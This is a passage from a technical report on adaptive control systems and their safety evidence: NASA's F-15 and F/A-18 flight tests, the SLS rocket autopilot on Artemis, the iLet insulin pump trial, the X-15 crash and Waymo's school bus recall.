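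Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the problem to a weight that fed the aircraft's roll motion into its pitch commands. A second weight, in the roll network, could have cancelled this effect, and increasing it in a model of the aircraft restored the normal roll response. In flight, the second weight hardly changed because the network had a dead zone, a range of small errors that it ignored. The designers had set the dead zone at 120% of the errors seen in simulated manoeuvres without a failure, and the roll errors stayed inside it even while the aircraft was oscillating. A narrower dead zone might have let the network correct the oscillation, but could also have made it react to harmless errors.

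The ratings are weak evidence for or against adaptation in general, because there were only two pilots and they were adapting too. Pilot A's rating without the network improved from 5 to 3 after more experience with the failure, which left less for the network to improve. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes call the later ratings "disappointingly benign". The pilots may also have affected what the network learned, since they often moved the stick diagonally to compensate for the failure, which mixed pitch and roll in the network's training data.

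### A less stable aircraft

The clearest benefit came in a different simulated failure, which Bosworth describes in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*. The flight computers changed how the canards responded to angle of attack, which made the aircraft less stable in pitch. To keep it stable, the controller had to respond strongly enough to each deviation. The table converts Bosworth's measurements into the percentage by which this response could have weakened before the aircraft became unstable.

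| Canard setting (more negative is worse) | Margin without adaptation | Margin with adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 46% | 52% |
| −1.0 | 30% | 53% |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% |
| −1.5 | 18% | 44% |
| −1.75 | 7% | Not yet flown |

Adaptation kept the margin above 40% at every setting where the pilots tried it. But Bosworth calculated these figures with the network's weights fixed at their average values during a test manoeuvre, so the figures describe the network at only one point in its training.

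In flight, the weights didn't always settle. At a setting of −1.5, the pilot repeated a manoeuvre in which he moved the stick back and forth at increasing speed. No aircraft could have kept up with the fastest movements, but the network still tried to correct the resulting errors by strengthening the controller's response further, until one weight reached its limit. The aircraft then followed the reference model more closely, but its margin against fast oscillations shrank. Bosworth warns that this could eventually have made the airframe vibrate.

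This resembles the runaway gain that Rohrs and colleagues described two decades earlier. The F-15's network received no measurement of its stability margin, so it would have responded to the loss of margin only once oscillations appeared. The limits on the weights were therefore an important part of the protection.

### An F/A-18 that imitated a rocket

In late 2013, NASA tested an adaptive autopilot for its Space Launch System rocket on an F/A-18 fighter. The autopilot adjusts a single number, between 0.5 and 2, that multiplies a conventional controller's commands. A jet can repeat a test many times, which is not possible during a rocket launch. *Adaptive Augmenting Control Flight Characterization Experiment on an F/A-18* (VanZwieten, Orr and colleagues, 2014) adds that the aircraft could detect failures and automatically return to a fail-safe mode, and that a test pilot could help it recover.

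Software suppressed the jet's normal behaviour in pitch and made it respond like the much slower rocket. On each run, the jet started about 35° nose-up and lowered its nose for around 70 seconds at the rate the rocket turns during its climb. The software also simulated the rocket's bending and the sloshing of its fuel. It ended the run if the simulated rocket bent by more than 5 feet at the tip or exceeded a limit on aerodynamic load.

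The team flew more than 100 of these trajectories, according to Wall, VanZwieten and colleagues, in *In-Flight Suppression of a Destabilized F/A-18 Structural Mode*. They flew each scenario with and without adaptation to test three objectives:

- The autopilot should adapt very little when the conventional controller is working well.
- It should follow the planned path more closely when that controller is performing poorly.
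- It should keep unstable motions that the model got wrong within a range that does no damage.

For the second objective, one scenario combined a sudden change in wind with two engines whose steering had jammed at full deflection. Hanson, Miller and colleagues (2015) report in *Launch Vehicle Manual Steering with Adaptive Augmenting Control* that the simulated rocket was lost without adaptation, but that with it the autopilot increased its response and regained control. The flight results closely matched the simulations.

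In another scenario, the software used the jet's ailerons, the movable surfaces on its wings, to reproduce an unstable bending of the rocket. Adaptation restored stability in simulation. In flight, however, the ailerons were more effective than the model predicted, so the motion was larger and adaptation only delayed the simulated loss of the rocket.

### Stopping a real vibration

The bending in those scenarios was simulated, but the team also tested the autopilot on a real vibration. The F/A-18's fuselage naturally bends about 9.5 times a second, and its standard controller filters out this frequency to avoid amplifying the bending. VanZwieten, Gilligan and colleagues describe in *In-Flight Suppression of an Unstable F/A-18 Structural Mode* how they deliberately amplified this vibration.

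They first measured the vibration by moving the tail surfaces at frequencies from 8 to 10.5 Hz. They then designed a filter that amplified commands near 9.5 Hz, and added a delay of 25 milliseconds. Together, the filter and the delay shifted the timing of the controller's corrections so that they reinforced the vibration instead of opposing it.

The team needed a vibration that would grow without adaptation but that the autopilot could stop. A vibration grows if the total gain around the control loop is above 1 at the frequency where the corrections reinforce it. The team chose settings with a predicted peak gain of about 1.46. The autopilot's strongest permitted adaptation could halve this to 0.73, which was low enough to stop the growth, but would have failed if the gain had been above 2.

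With adaptation off, a two-second test signal started the vibration, which grew until the tail surfaces couldn't move any faster and the pilot could feel it in the cockpit. The vibration also started quickly with adaptation on, but the autopilot reduced its gain and kept the tail movements much smaller. Wall and colleagues describe this as the first time an adaptive controller had suppressed this kind of interaction between controls and structure on a crewed aircraft in flight.

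On the next flight, the same settings produced a weaker vibration, and the aircraft may not have been unstable at all. The probable reason is that the jet was carrying less fuel. It had about 8,000 pounds during the measurements that VanZwieten and colleagues used for their design and 7,200 during the successful test, but only about 3,000 during the repeat. Burning fuel changes an aircraft's mass and its distribution, so the carefully measured model had become inaccurate even though nothing had broken.

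### When the pilot looks like a vibration

NASA was also considering whether to let astronauts steer the rocket by hand, so two pilots flew 25 of the trajectories manually. Hanson and colleagues compared manual runs with and without adaptation in normal conditions, where it should have made almost no difference. In three of four comparisons, adaptation increased the pilot's workload and led to equal or worse ratings.

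The autopilot detects vibrations from rapid changes in the control commands, but a pilot who steers briskly also produces rapid changes. The autopilot treated these as vibration and reduced its gain. The vehicle then responded more sluggishly, so the pilot made larger corrections, which reduced the gain further. In one run with a simulated engine failure, the adaptive number swung between 0.5 and 2, which made the response unpredictable. The same pilot did better on a second attempt by steering more gently. Hanson and colleagues point out that gentle steering is hard to rely on, because pilots tend to steer more aggressively in an emergency.

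Adaptation helped when the conventional controller was responding too strongly. In one scenario with sloshing fuel, a pilot lost the simulated rocket after about 48 seconds without adaptation but completed the run with it. Overall, though, Hanson and colleagues advised against combining manual steering with the adaptive autopilot unless engineers changed the design, for example by filtering the pilot's commands.

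The autopilot's limits kept its correction between half and double the normal response, but a wrong adjustment caused by this error in attribution was still enough to make the vehicle harder to fly.

### About an hour of adaptive flight

The flights are good evidence that adaptation can help a physical machine while fixed limits contain its mistakes, but much weaker evidence of how often the combination would fail. About 100 rocket-like trajectories of 70 seconds come to roughly two hours, and the autopilot was adapting for only about half of that time. Even if nothing had gone wrong in that hour, the failure rate could still have been as high as three an hour, at 95% confidence. The engineers had also chosen the scenarios in advance, so the tests couldn't show how the autopilot would handle a failure that nobody had thought of.

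Months of wear and continuous adaptation raise further problems that neither the F-15 nor the F/A-18 programme tested. The F-15 controller's weights were still changing after a few minutes of manoeuvres, and the F/A-18's vibration changed as it burned fuel.

The test environments were also unusually simple. Fisac and colleagues' drone flew in a room where cameras supplied its exact position, and the F/A-18's pilot moved to another part of the test airspace when there was traffic. A delivery drone or a car has to estimate its own position and share its space with people who react to it. Only the indoor drone changed its safety envelope during flight. On both jets, the limits that protected the pilot stayed fixed while the controller learned.

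## Adaptive controllers in service: a crewed rocket and insulin pumps

The adaptive autopilot from the F/A-18 tests has since flown on the rocket it was designed for, NASA's Space Launch System (SLS). Some people with diabetes rely on insulin pumps that adjust doses automatically. The autopilot and the pumps' controllers both adapt based on the results of their own actions, and both had to pass a formal review before anyone's life depended on them.

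A conventional rocket autopilot compares where the rocket is pointing with where it should point, and swivels the engines to reduce the difference. If the gain, the strength of this response, is too low, an aerodynamically unstable rocket can tumble. If it's too high, the steering can make the fuel slosh or the long body bend back and forth. Engineers therefore use a model of the rocket to work out a schedule of gains before launch.

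That model can be wrong. *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues, 2023) describes two rockets lost this way. Engineers had misjudged the frequency at which the Conestoga rocket would bend, and in 1995 its steering oscillated until it ran out of hydraulic fluid. A Delta III also ran out of fluid in 1998, after a different modelling error caused excessive roll commands. VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues think an adaptive gain might have saved both rockets, but they helped to design one, and their claim can't be tested on the original launches.

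### How the gain adapts

Adaptive Augmenting Control (AAC) multiplies the conventional autopilot's commands by a number k. Roll, pitch and yaw each have their own k, and a value of 1 leaves the commands unchanged. Without its limits, and with a slightly simplified filter, the version that flew follows the rule

rate of change of k = c × (E − S − (k − 1)).

E measures how badly the rocket is following its commands, S measures unwanted vibration, and c sets the speed of adaptation.

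The software calculates E by simulating how a healthy rocket would respond to the same guidance commands and comparing this with the actual motion. *Robust, Practical Adaptive Control for Launch Vehicles* (Orr and VanZwieten, 2012) describes the original design, which squares the difference. An error a tenth as large then has a hundredth of the effect, so the small errors of a normal flight barely change the gain.

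S comes from a "spectral damper", which *Space Launch System Implementation of Adaptive Augmenting Control* (Wall, Orr and VanZwieten, 2014) describes. The software takes the steering command before multiplying it by k, subtracts the part that came from guidance, and keeps only the frequencies at which the fuel sloshes, the body bends or the actuators lag. It then squares and smooths what remains to get a positive number that grows with the vibration.

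The last term, −(k − 1), is the leakage term, which always pulls k back towards 1. If E and S stay constant, k settles at 1 + E − S. For example, if a gust makes the rocket sluggish and E rises to 0.6, the gain climbs to 1.6. If the stronger steering then starts a vibration with S = 0.4, the gain drops to 1.2. Once E and S fall to zero, k returns to 1. With c at 0.5 per second, k closes 63% of the remaining gap every two seconds.

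This avoids the runaway gain that Rohrs and colleagues found in 1980s adaptive controllers. A small constant error can only hold the gain at a somewhat higher value, because the leakage term offsets the error's effect. The flown version also filters constant errors out of E, so a large steady error doesn't hold the gain at its upper limit.

### Limits of 0.5 and 2

If E rose to 3, the rule would take k to 4, but hard limits prevent this. In the NASA documents from 2012 to 2017, the limits on k are 0.5 and 2, both set from a conventional safety margin.

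The gain margin is the factor by which the gain could change before the rocket becomes unstable. Engineers express it in decibels, as 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the factor, so a factor of 2 is about 6 dB. Rockets are usually required to have a margin of at least 6 dB in both directions, so they must stay stable if the gain doubles or halves. AAC may therefore change the gain by up to a factor of 2 in either direction, which uses all of the required margin.

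Orr and VanZwieten's example of a typical rocket, 30 seconds after launch, has an upper margin of 6.0 dB, so doubling the gain brings it to the verge of oscillating about once every 1.8 seconds. Its lower margin is 11 dB, so the gain could fall to 28% of its normal value before the rocket became unstable. AAC's lower limit of 50% is well above that.

A fault that drove k to its upper limit of 2 would therefore put this rocket on the edge of instability if the rocket matched its model. The 6 dB margin is meant to cover modelling errors, but a malfunctioning AAC would use up the same margin. If the engines also turned the rocket 20% more strongly than the model predicted, the total gain would be 2.4 times the planned value and the rocket would be unstable. It would then depend on the spectral damper to detect the oscillation and reduce k.

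When AAC works properly, it adds to the margin. If a modelling error meant that the rocket responded three times as strongly as planned, a fixed gain would fail, because the limit is twice the planned response. AAC could halve the response to 1.5 times the planned value, which is stable.

The limits don't prove that the rocket will be stable, even if it matches its model. A gain margin applies to a constant gain, and a gain that keeps changing can destabilise a system that would be stable at every fixed value in the range.

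### What each analysis could prove

From 2014 to 2016, the SLS programme and the NASA Engineering and Safety Center examined AAC with several methods, because the standard ones hardly applied. *Evaluating the Stability of NASA's Space Launch System with Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall, 2017) explains that standard stability analysis approximates a system by its behaviour for very small errors. AAC's adaptation depends on the square of the error, which is practically zero when the error is very small, so the approximation removes the adaptation that the engineers wanted to study.

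| Analysis | What it could establish | What it couldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov proof | The error and leakage terms push the rocket towards stability | Anything about the spectral damper or the hard limits |
| Conventional analysis at fixed gains | The effect of holding k anywhere from 0.5 to 2 | The effect of a moving gain |
| Circle criterion | How far the gain could vary over time without causing instability | How AAC would actually move the gain |
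| Stability margins from simulated flights | How much margin AAC adds | Stability at each moment, since the rocket can fly through brief unstable periods |
| Random variation of the rocket and weather | AAC does little when conditions are as expected | How AAC behaves when it has to work hard |
| 48 extreme scenarios | AAC helps in failures that engineers thought of | Anything about other failures |

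A Lyapunov proof shows that the controller always reduces a quantity, similar to energy, that grows with the error. AAC's original design had no such proof, because the signal that determined k wasn't the signal that k multiplied. The assessment team found that the design could be proved stable if it used the same signal in both places and squared the error. NASA adopted the team's recommendations on this.

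The proof guarantees only that k stays bounded. That bound could be 3, but the real k cannot exceed 2, and only simulation can show whether the rocket recovers in that case.

No known stability proof covered the spectral damper, so engineers instead used describing functions, which approximate how a nonlinear system responds to an oscillation of a given size and frequency. This analysis helped them choose AAC's settings and correct unintended behaviour that had appeared in a few simulations.

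Unlike the Lyapunov proof, the circle criterion ignores how AAC works and lets the gain vary in any pattern within a range. A rocket that passes remains stable under even the worst of these patterns. However, the theorem assumes that the gain does not depend on the rocket's past behavior, and AAC's gain does. The analysis also assumed that the rocket matched its model. VanZwieten and colleagues therefore treat the result as a check on whether the limits are reasonable.

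To measure the benefit, the team ran detailed flight simulations with and without AAC, changing the fixed gain until the rocket became unstable. AAC added 5 dB of margin on average, close to the 6 dB that its limits allow in theory. With that addition, a rocket that could tolerate a doubling of its gain would tolerate a factor of about 3.5. The added margin fell to as little as 2.8 dB while the rocket was deliberately wiggling its engines to collect data, because NASA makes AAC less sensitive then. Phase margin measures tolerance of delay, and the guideline is 30°. AAC reduced it by about 5°, but only when the team added a severe delay.

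The random simulations are good evidence that AAC does no harm in expected conditions, but they provide almost no evidence about whether it can save a rocket. Each simulation varied about 450 properties, such as winds, thrust and fuel sloshing, and AAC made almost no difference to the results because the conventional autopilot was sufficient on its own. Doubling most of the variations changed little, but this wider test left out larger errors in the bending and the engine steering, which are among the errors that AAC was built to handle.

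The evidence for that comes from the extreme scenarios. In one, the body's bending became unstable after the boosters separated. Without AAC, the engine actuators swung back and forth past the limit at which the simulation counted the rocket as lost. With AAC, the gain fell and the actuators moved far less. The only limit they exceeded was their specified workload, near the end of the burn. In another scenario, the team cut the autopilot's fixed gains until the rocket was aerodynamically unstable. AAC raised k and held the motion to a small, steady oscillation. AAC limited the instability but didn't remove it, which is enough for a rocket that has to last about eight minutes.

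Some of the aims conflicted. Changes to the algorithm before a major design review in 2015 made k move more than necessary in ordinary conditions, so the assessment team recommended rebalancing the settings. NASA finalised the Artemis I flight software in 2016 and repeated the key analyses as its models of the rocket changed. In flight, k could adapt only by a fixed rule and within fixed limits.

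### Artemis I and Artemis II

SLS first flew on 16 November 2022, on the uncrewed Artemis I mission. AAC was active from liftoff until the main engines shut down. According to VanZwieten and colleagues' 2023 account, the gains generally stayed within 10% of 1, except in yaw between 110 and 130 seconds, when the two solid boosters were burning out and could push unevenly. Engineers had expected AAC to respond then, and the yaw gain stayed well inside the range from their simulations.

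After the boosters separated, the roll gain changed more than the simulations had predicted, probably because of friction in the bearings on which the engines swivel. When engineers added this friction to the pre-flight models, the simulated roll gain also changed more.

Wall, Russell and colleagues (2023) explain in *Flight Performance and Stability of Space Launch System Core Stage Thrust Vector Control* why the models had left out the friction. SLS reuses the Space Shuttle's engine bearings, and decades of experience suggested that their friction was negligible in flight, but ground firings of the complete core stage showed that it wasn't. With cautious assumptions, the updated models predicted that the engines might swing by about 0.1° every five to ten seconds after booster separation. NASA checked the effect on the structure, hydraulics and separation events, and accepted the risk.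 The flight data contained small movements with about the predicted period, but no clear, regular oscillation.

Unmodelled effects like this one undermine proofs about adaptive controllers, though here the effect was small. The engineers found it by firing the engines rather than by analysing AAC. The models were accurate in other respects. Fleck, VanZwieten Cook and colleagues (2025) found in *Independent Verification and Validation for Artemis I Ascent Integrated Flight Performance Simulation* that separately developed simulations generally agreed closely with the flight data.

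Artemis I supports the claim that AAC doesn't interfere with a healthy rocket. Nothing failed on that flight, so the evidence that AAC can rescue a failing rocket still comes only from the simulations and the F/A-18 flights.

SLS launched four astronauts on Artemis II on 1 April 2026. NASA's initial assessment (2026) reports that the rocket met its objectives and placed the Orion spacecraft accurately, but doesn't mention AAC. NASA's *SLS (Space Launch System) Avionics*, last updated in December 2024, states that Artemis II would use the same flight software as Artemis I "with a few changes". AAC therefore very probably flew with the crew, but neither source shows how much its gains changed during the flight.

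### An insulin pump that learns its doses

Unlike AAC, which retains nothing from a disturbance once it has passed, an adaptive insulin pump has to keep past data to learn how much insulin a particular person needs.

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin damages the body over years, and too much can make a person unconscious within hours. An automated insulin system combines a pump with a sensor under the skin that measures glucose every five minutes. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared one such system, Beta Bionics' iLet, in May 2023 for people aged six and over with type 1 diabetes.

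Most automated pumps need a doctor to enter starting doses and the user to count the carbohydrates in each meal. The iLet starts from body weight alone. Every five minutes, it calculates the next dose from the latest glucose readings and the insulin it has recently given. Over a longer period, it adjusts the steady background supply of insulin to what the person has needed.

The pump learns meal doses separately. The user announces breakfast, lunch or dinner and whether the meal is the usual size for them, larger or smaller. The pump gives about three quarters of the insulin it estimates the meal will need, then adds more if glucose stays high. Holding back a quarter is sensible because the pump can add insulin later but can't take any out. If usual breakfasts turn out to need 8 units in total, the pump moves towards giving 6 units at the start.

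The glucose target doesn't adapt. The user or doctor sets it to 110, 120 or 130 mg/dL (about 6.1, 6.7 or 7.2 mmol/L), and the pump can't lower it, even after a week of good results. The procedure for learning doses is also fixed.

The pump can still attribute a result to the wrong cause. If a user announces breakfast and then skips it, the insulin lowers glucose because there was no meal, not because the usual dose is too large. If the tube under the skin becomes blocked, glucose rises even though the pump has recorded the insulin as delivered, so the person could appear to need more insulin than they do.

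The Bionic Pancreas Research Group tested the system in *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (2022). At 16 American clinics, the researchers randomly assigned 219 people to the iLet and 107 to their usual insulin treatment with a continuous glucose sensor. The participants were 6 to 79 years old, and the trial lasted 13 weeks.

| Outcome | iLet | Usual treatment |
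|---|---|---|
| Glycated haemoglobin at the start | 7.9% | 7.7% |
| Glycated haemoglobin after 13 weeks | 7.3% | 7.7% |
| Severe low-glucose events per 100 person-years | 17.7 | 10.8 |

Glycated haemoglobin reflects average glucose over the previous two to three months, and lower is better for most people with diabetes. After adjustment, it was 0.5 percentage points lower in the iLet group than in the comparison group, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 0.6. The iLet group also spent about 2.6 more hours a day in the recommended glucose range.

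The pump achieved this without making dangerously low glucose more common. Time below 54 mg/dL (3 mmol/L) was practically the same in both groups, and the upper end of the 95% interval was an increase of about half a minute a day. The result is this precise because each sensor produces 288 readings a day, or about 26,000 per person over the trial.

Severe events, in which a person needs someone else's help, are much rarer. The rates were 17.7 per 100 person-years with the iLet and 10.8 with usual treatment, which correspond to about 10 events and 3 events. If the events were independent, the true rate with the iLet could be anything from about 0.4 to 9 times the rate with usual treatment. The higher number may well be due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a serious increase. Detecting a real difference of this size with 80% probability would take about 470 person-years in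 each group, and this trial had about 55 with the iLet and 27 with usual treatment.

The trial compared the whole system with usual treatment, so it also can't show how much of the benefit came from learning. Measuring that would require a third group whose pumps ran the same software but stopped updating the learned doses after, for example, the first two weeks.

### Conditions that other machines lack

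Both controllers get frequent feedback on small errors, so they can detect a problem before it becomes a disaster. AAC compares the rocket with its reference model throughout the flight, and the pump detects the effect of a dose within an hour or two. By contrast, the braking vehicle measures its brakes only when it uses them, and a driverless car may go millions of miles without the kind of crash its safety layer is meant to prevent.

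These controllers also still get useful feedback after they intervene. A rocket's tracking error is informative whatever the gain was, and the pump has a record of the insulin dose it commanded. By contrast, when a car brakes for a pedestrian, no sensor can measure whether the pedestrian would have stepped back.

AAC's narrow range is harder to copy. Engineers could analyse it because AAC adapts only one number per axis, and they already knew how to express that number's effect as a gain margin. Most retrained neural networks have no comparable margin. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' certified regions are the closest equivalent, but so far they exist only for classifiers.

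The pump doesn't fully meet this condition either. People of the same weight can need very different amounts of insulin, so a range as narrow as AAC's would make the pump useless to many of them. The trial is therefore more important for the pump than any single proof. A trial of a few hundred people is feasible only because glucose is easy to measure.

A wider range is less dangerous if there is time to correct a mistake. Glucose usually falls slowly enough for the pump to stop and sound an alarm, and for the user to eat some sugar. The braking vehicle has no time to recover at its operating limit, where its brakes are already fully on and doubling the command would change nothing.

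## Case reports: the X-15 crash and the robotaxi recalls

The MH-96, an adaptive autopilot from the 1960s, had no normal gain to return to after a disturbance, unlike the SLS autopilot. It kept raising its gain until the aircraft was about to oscillate. On 15 November 1967, it was helping to control the rocket plane X-15-3 when the aircraft broke up in a dive, killing the pilot, Michael Adams.

Waymo's robotaxi fleet learns far more slowly, over weeks or months, and people review the changes. Even so, two of its driving faults came back after the company released a fix.

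A single case can prove that a kind of failure is possible, and a good reconstruction can show which steps led to it. But one case can't establish how often the failure happens, and it rarely settles whether a different controller would have prevented it.

### How the MH-96 found its gain

No fixed gain suited a whole X-15 flight. A B-52 bomber released the aircraft at about 45,000 feet, a rocket engine carried it upward, and it glided back to land, on average about 12 minutes after release. At the top of the highest flights, its tail surfaces had almost no air to push against. Air is about twelve times as dense at 65,000 feet as at 118,000 feet, so at the same speed, a degree of tail movement turns the aircraft roughly twelve times as strongly at the lower altitude.

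NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the MH-96 dealt with this. A simple model calculated how fast the aircraft should rotate in response to the pilot's stick. The autopilot compared this with the measured rate and multiplied the difference by the gain to get a command for the tail. Meanwhile, it raised the gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, which happens at the edge of instability. NASA calls the gain at this point the critical gain.

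Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, express the rule with a signal y:

y = |filtered command| − threshold.

The filter keeps only the frequencies at which instability should appear. The gain falls when y is positive, meaning that the filtered oscillation exceeds the threshold, and rises when y is negative. With a threshold of 1°, for example, an oscillation of 1.5° would lower the gain and one of 0.4° would let it rise.

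The rule's main attraction was that it needs no accurate model of the aerodynamics. But it raises the gain whenever the signal is quiet, much as the conformal update rule lets a system take more risk after each loss-free decision. The gain therefore keeps rising if something hides the oscillation.

NASA found that the signal could lead the autopilot to set the gain too low or too high. Electrical noise, turbulence and the pilot's stick movements could resemble an oscillation and push the gain too low. On one flight, electrical noise made the autopilot perform so badly that the pilot switched to manual control of the small rockets that steer the aircraft in thin air. Slack in the mechanical controls absorbed small oscillations, so the gain drifted above its critical value until a larger disturbance made the controls shake.

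### The 64 earlier flights

The MH-96 flew 65 times, starting in December 1961, and seemed successful until the last flight. Pilots rated the X-15 that carried it about as highly as the other two, which had fixed gains, and more highly where the air was thin. During re-entry, the MH-96's higher gain damped out most of the aircraft's oscillations before aerodynamic forces built up. NASA considered the MH-96 superior for flights out of the atmosphere.

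Pilots usually didn't notice when an electronic component in the X-15's adaptive control system failed, because of the backup channels, monitors and adapting gain. NASA counted this as a strength, but it also meant a pilot could be flying with a fault and not know to allow for it.

On two flights, however, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. The X-15 used the same pair of tail surfaces for pitch and roll, and they could move no faster than 26° per second. A surface commanded to swing 10° each way once a second would fall behind, because it would have to reach 63° per second. In the incident that NASA describes in detail, a modest pitch command combined with some roll reached a speed limit because the pitch gain was at its maximum, far above the critical value. Pitch corrections then used all the available movement and left none for roll.

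The autopilot should have lowered the gain in response to the oscillation. But the large commands saturated its electronics, which kept the filter from detecting the oscillation, so the gain went up. Rohrs and colleagues later analysed this kind of runaway gain in theory.

After 64 flights without a loss, the loss rate could still be as high as about 1 in 22 flights, at 95% confidence. The two roll incidents were more informative than the other 62 flights combined, because they showed how the autopilot could lose control of the aircraft.

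### The fatal flight

Dydek and colleagues took the sequence of events largely from Adams's radio conversation with the ground. At 85,000 feet, an electrical disturbance slightly degraded the controls, and Adams switched to backup systems. A planned manoeuvre to rock the wings from side to side went further than intended. The aircraft's heading then began to drift.

The drift paused at the peak of the flight, 266,000 feet, with the nose 15° to the right. It then resumed until the X-15 was descending with its nose at right angles to its flight path. The aircraft entered a spin at Mach 5, five times the speed of sound.

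Adams recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet, but the aircraft was upside down and diving at Mach 4.7. The MH-96 then began to oscillate and prevented further recovery. The aircraft broke apart at about 65,000 feet, under 15 g vertically and 8 g sideways. A vertical dive at that speed would take about 11 seconds to fall from 118,000 to 65,000 feet, so there was little time to find out what was wrong.

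NASA attributes the end of the flight to the same problem seen in the two roll incidents. Saturation in one axis removed control in the other, and the motions left over from the spin continued until they broke the airframe.

### The reconstruction

Dydek and colleagues built a simulation of the X-15 and the MH-96 to find conditions that could have led to the crash. They had no recorded data from the flight, so they modeled the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one of the two tail surfaces, 80 seconds into the flight.

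The simulation reproduced much of the sequence. The heading drifted and then stayed near 15° for over a minute. The aircraft left its planned path near the peak and went into a spin, and the oscillation in the adaptive gain appeared. But the wing-rocking was not excessive, and because the simulation didn't include the pilot's recovery technique, the aircraft never recovered from the spin.

The second difference is important because, in NASA's account, the decisive oscillation began after Adams had recovered. The simulated aircraft never reached that situation, so the reconstruction tests a related failure rather than the same one. It shows that a large, sudden loss of control power is enough to defeat the MH-96, but not that such a loss occurred.

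They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, which recovered from the same fault and completed the flight. This controller adjusts many parameters instead of one gain per axis. It also calculates how much of the tracking error comes from surfaces that have reached their limits, and adapts only to the rest. The limiter on NASA's F-15 paused the network's learning for a similar reason. The MH-96 had no protection of this kind, so it kept adapting to signals that its saturation had distorted.

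Dydek and colleagues conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with the modern controller. One simulated fault can't support so broad a claim, especially when the controller's equations were written to handle that type of fault. Those equations limit how far the control surfaces can move, whereas NASA's account of the accident concerns how fast they could move. The summary of a fuller version, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), is more careful. It describes how the controller and the aircraft "might have led" to the crash, and names the new design after the one type of saturation it handles.

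### How much of the loss was due to adaptation

Adaptive control probably removed the pilot's last chance of surviving the X-15's spin, but it doesn't explain the spin well. Engineers often cite it as the cause of the crash, but the aircraft had already drifted off its heading, spun and recovered before the autopilot's oscillation became decisive. The accident board attributed the loss of heading mainly to the pilot, citing distraction, a misread instrument and possible vertigo, with the electrical disturbance adding to his workload.

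Even that last step had several causes. NASA notes that engineers had fitted the MH-96 to an existing mechanical control system, which let the pilot issue commands larger than the electronics could handle. Pitch and roll also shared the same control surfaces. An adaptive gain might not have failed this way on an aircraft with separate surfaces, and a fixed gain set too high could have saturated the same slow actuators. No one can rerun the flight with a fixed gain, so it remains uncertain how much adaptation was to blame.

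### From a robotaxi incident to a software release

When field monitoring or an outside report reveals a problem, Waymo's engineers look for the cause and change the software. A Field Safety Committee can order an early software release or restrict where the cars drive. Once the change passes its tests, Waymo sends it to the fleet in stages. A separate Safety Board decides whether the problem calls for a recall.

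A recall here is a formal notice of a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Waymo owns all the affected cars and updates their software itself, so it may finish the repair before it files the notice.

### Passing stopped school buses

US drivers generally have to stop when a school bus has stopped with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, traces violations of this rule by Waymo's cars to a software release dated 20 August 2025. The cars already had a feature that made them move if they were blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, so a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly classify itself as blocking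 the bus and drive on.

The older feature caused no such problem until a different component changed. Testing either part alone could easily have missed the problem, so Zhou and colleagues want engineers to check the whole system before releasing an update.

The first known violation came on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed it. In October, Waymo's engineers noticed that such events were becoming more frequent and identified the cause. The Field Safety Committee approved an urgent fix on 30 October, and Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November, finishing 56 days after the first known violation. NHTSA estimated that the fleet drove about two million miles a week that autumn, so cars with the faulty software may have driven up to 16 million miles in that time.

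Waymo's Safety Board decided on 2 December to recall 3,067 vehicles, after reviewing data that included how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

By then, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations. TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that five came after Waymo had assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those cars may not yet have received the new software. But The Washington Times (2025) reported that Austin officials knew of at least three violations after the rollout had ended, which a delayed update can't explain.

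The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools when children were arriving or leaving. Tanya Topka, who directed NHTSA's defect investigations, asked the company on 24 November whether it would comply. Waymo declined to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The company believed its fix had already made its cars better than human drivers around school buses.

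### The same outcome from a different cause

An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 shows how hard it can be to judge such a fix. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigator, describes an empty Waymo car that correctly stopped for a school bus. The car's software then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

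The district recorded this as another illegal pass after the update, but the car had stopped as it should, and the immediate cause was a person's wrong answer. The November software change could have worked perfectly without preventing this violation. A count of violations can show that the whole service remains unsafe around buses, but engineers need to know the cause of each one to tell whether a particular correction worked.

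Five human drivers also passed the stopped bus. This supports Waymo's argument that people often break this law too, but it does not excuse human or automated drivers.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal review of the recall, covering 2,895 vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. NHTSA will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

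The fact that most incidents came after the fix doesn't prove that it failed, because the periods before and after it differ in length. Suppose there were 20 violations in the two months before the fix was complete and 30 in the following four months of school. Most would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 10 to 7.5. The actual totals aren't public because NHTSA's filing marks them as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Still, the later incidents show that the fix did not end illegal passing.

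Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations since March. This is some evidence of improvement, but schools close for the summer, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records and pursues it. The first known violation, in September 2025, didn't lead to a citation.

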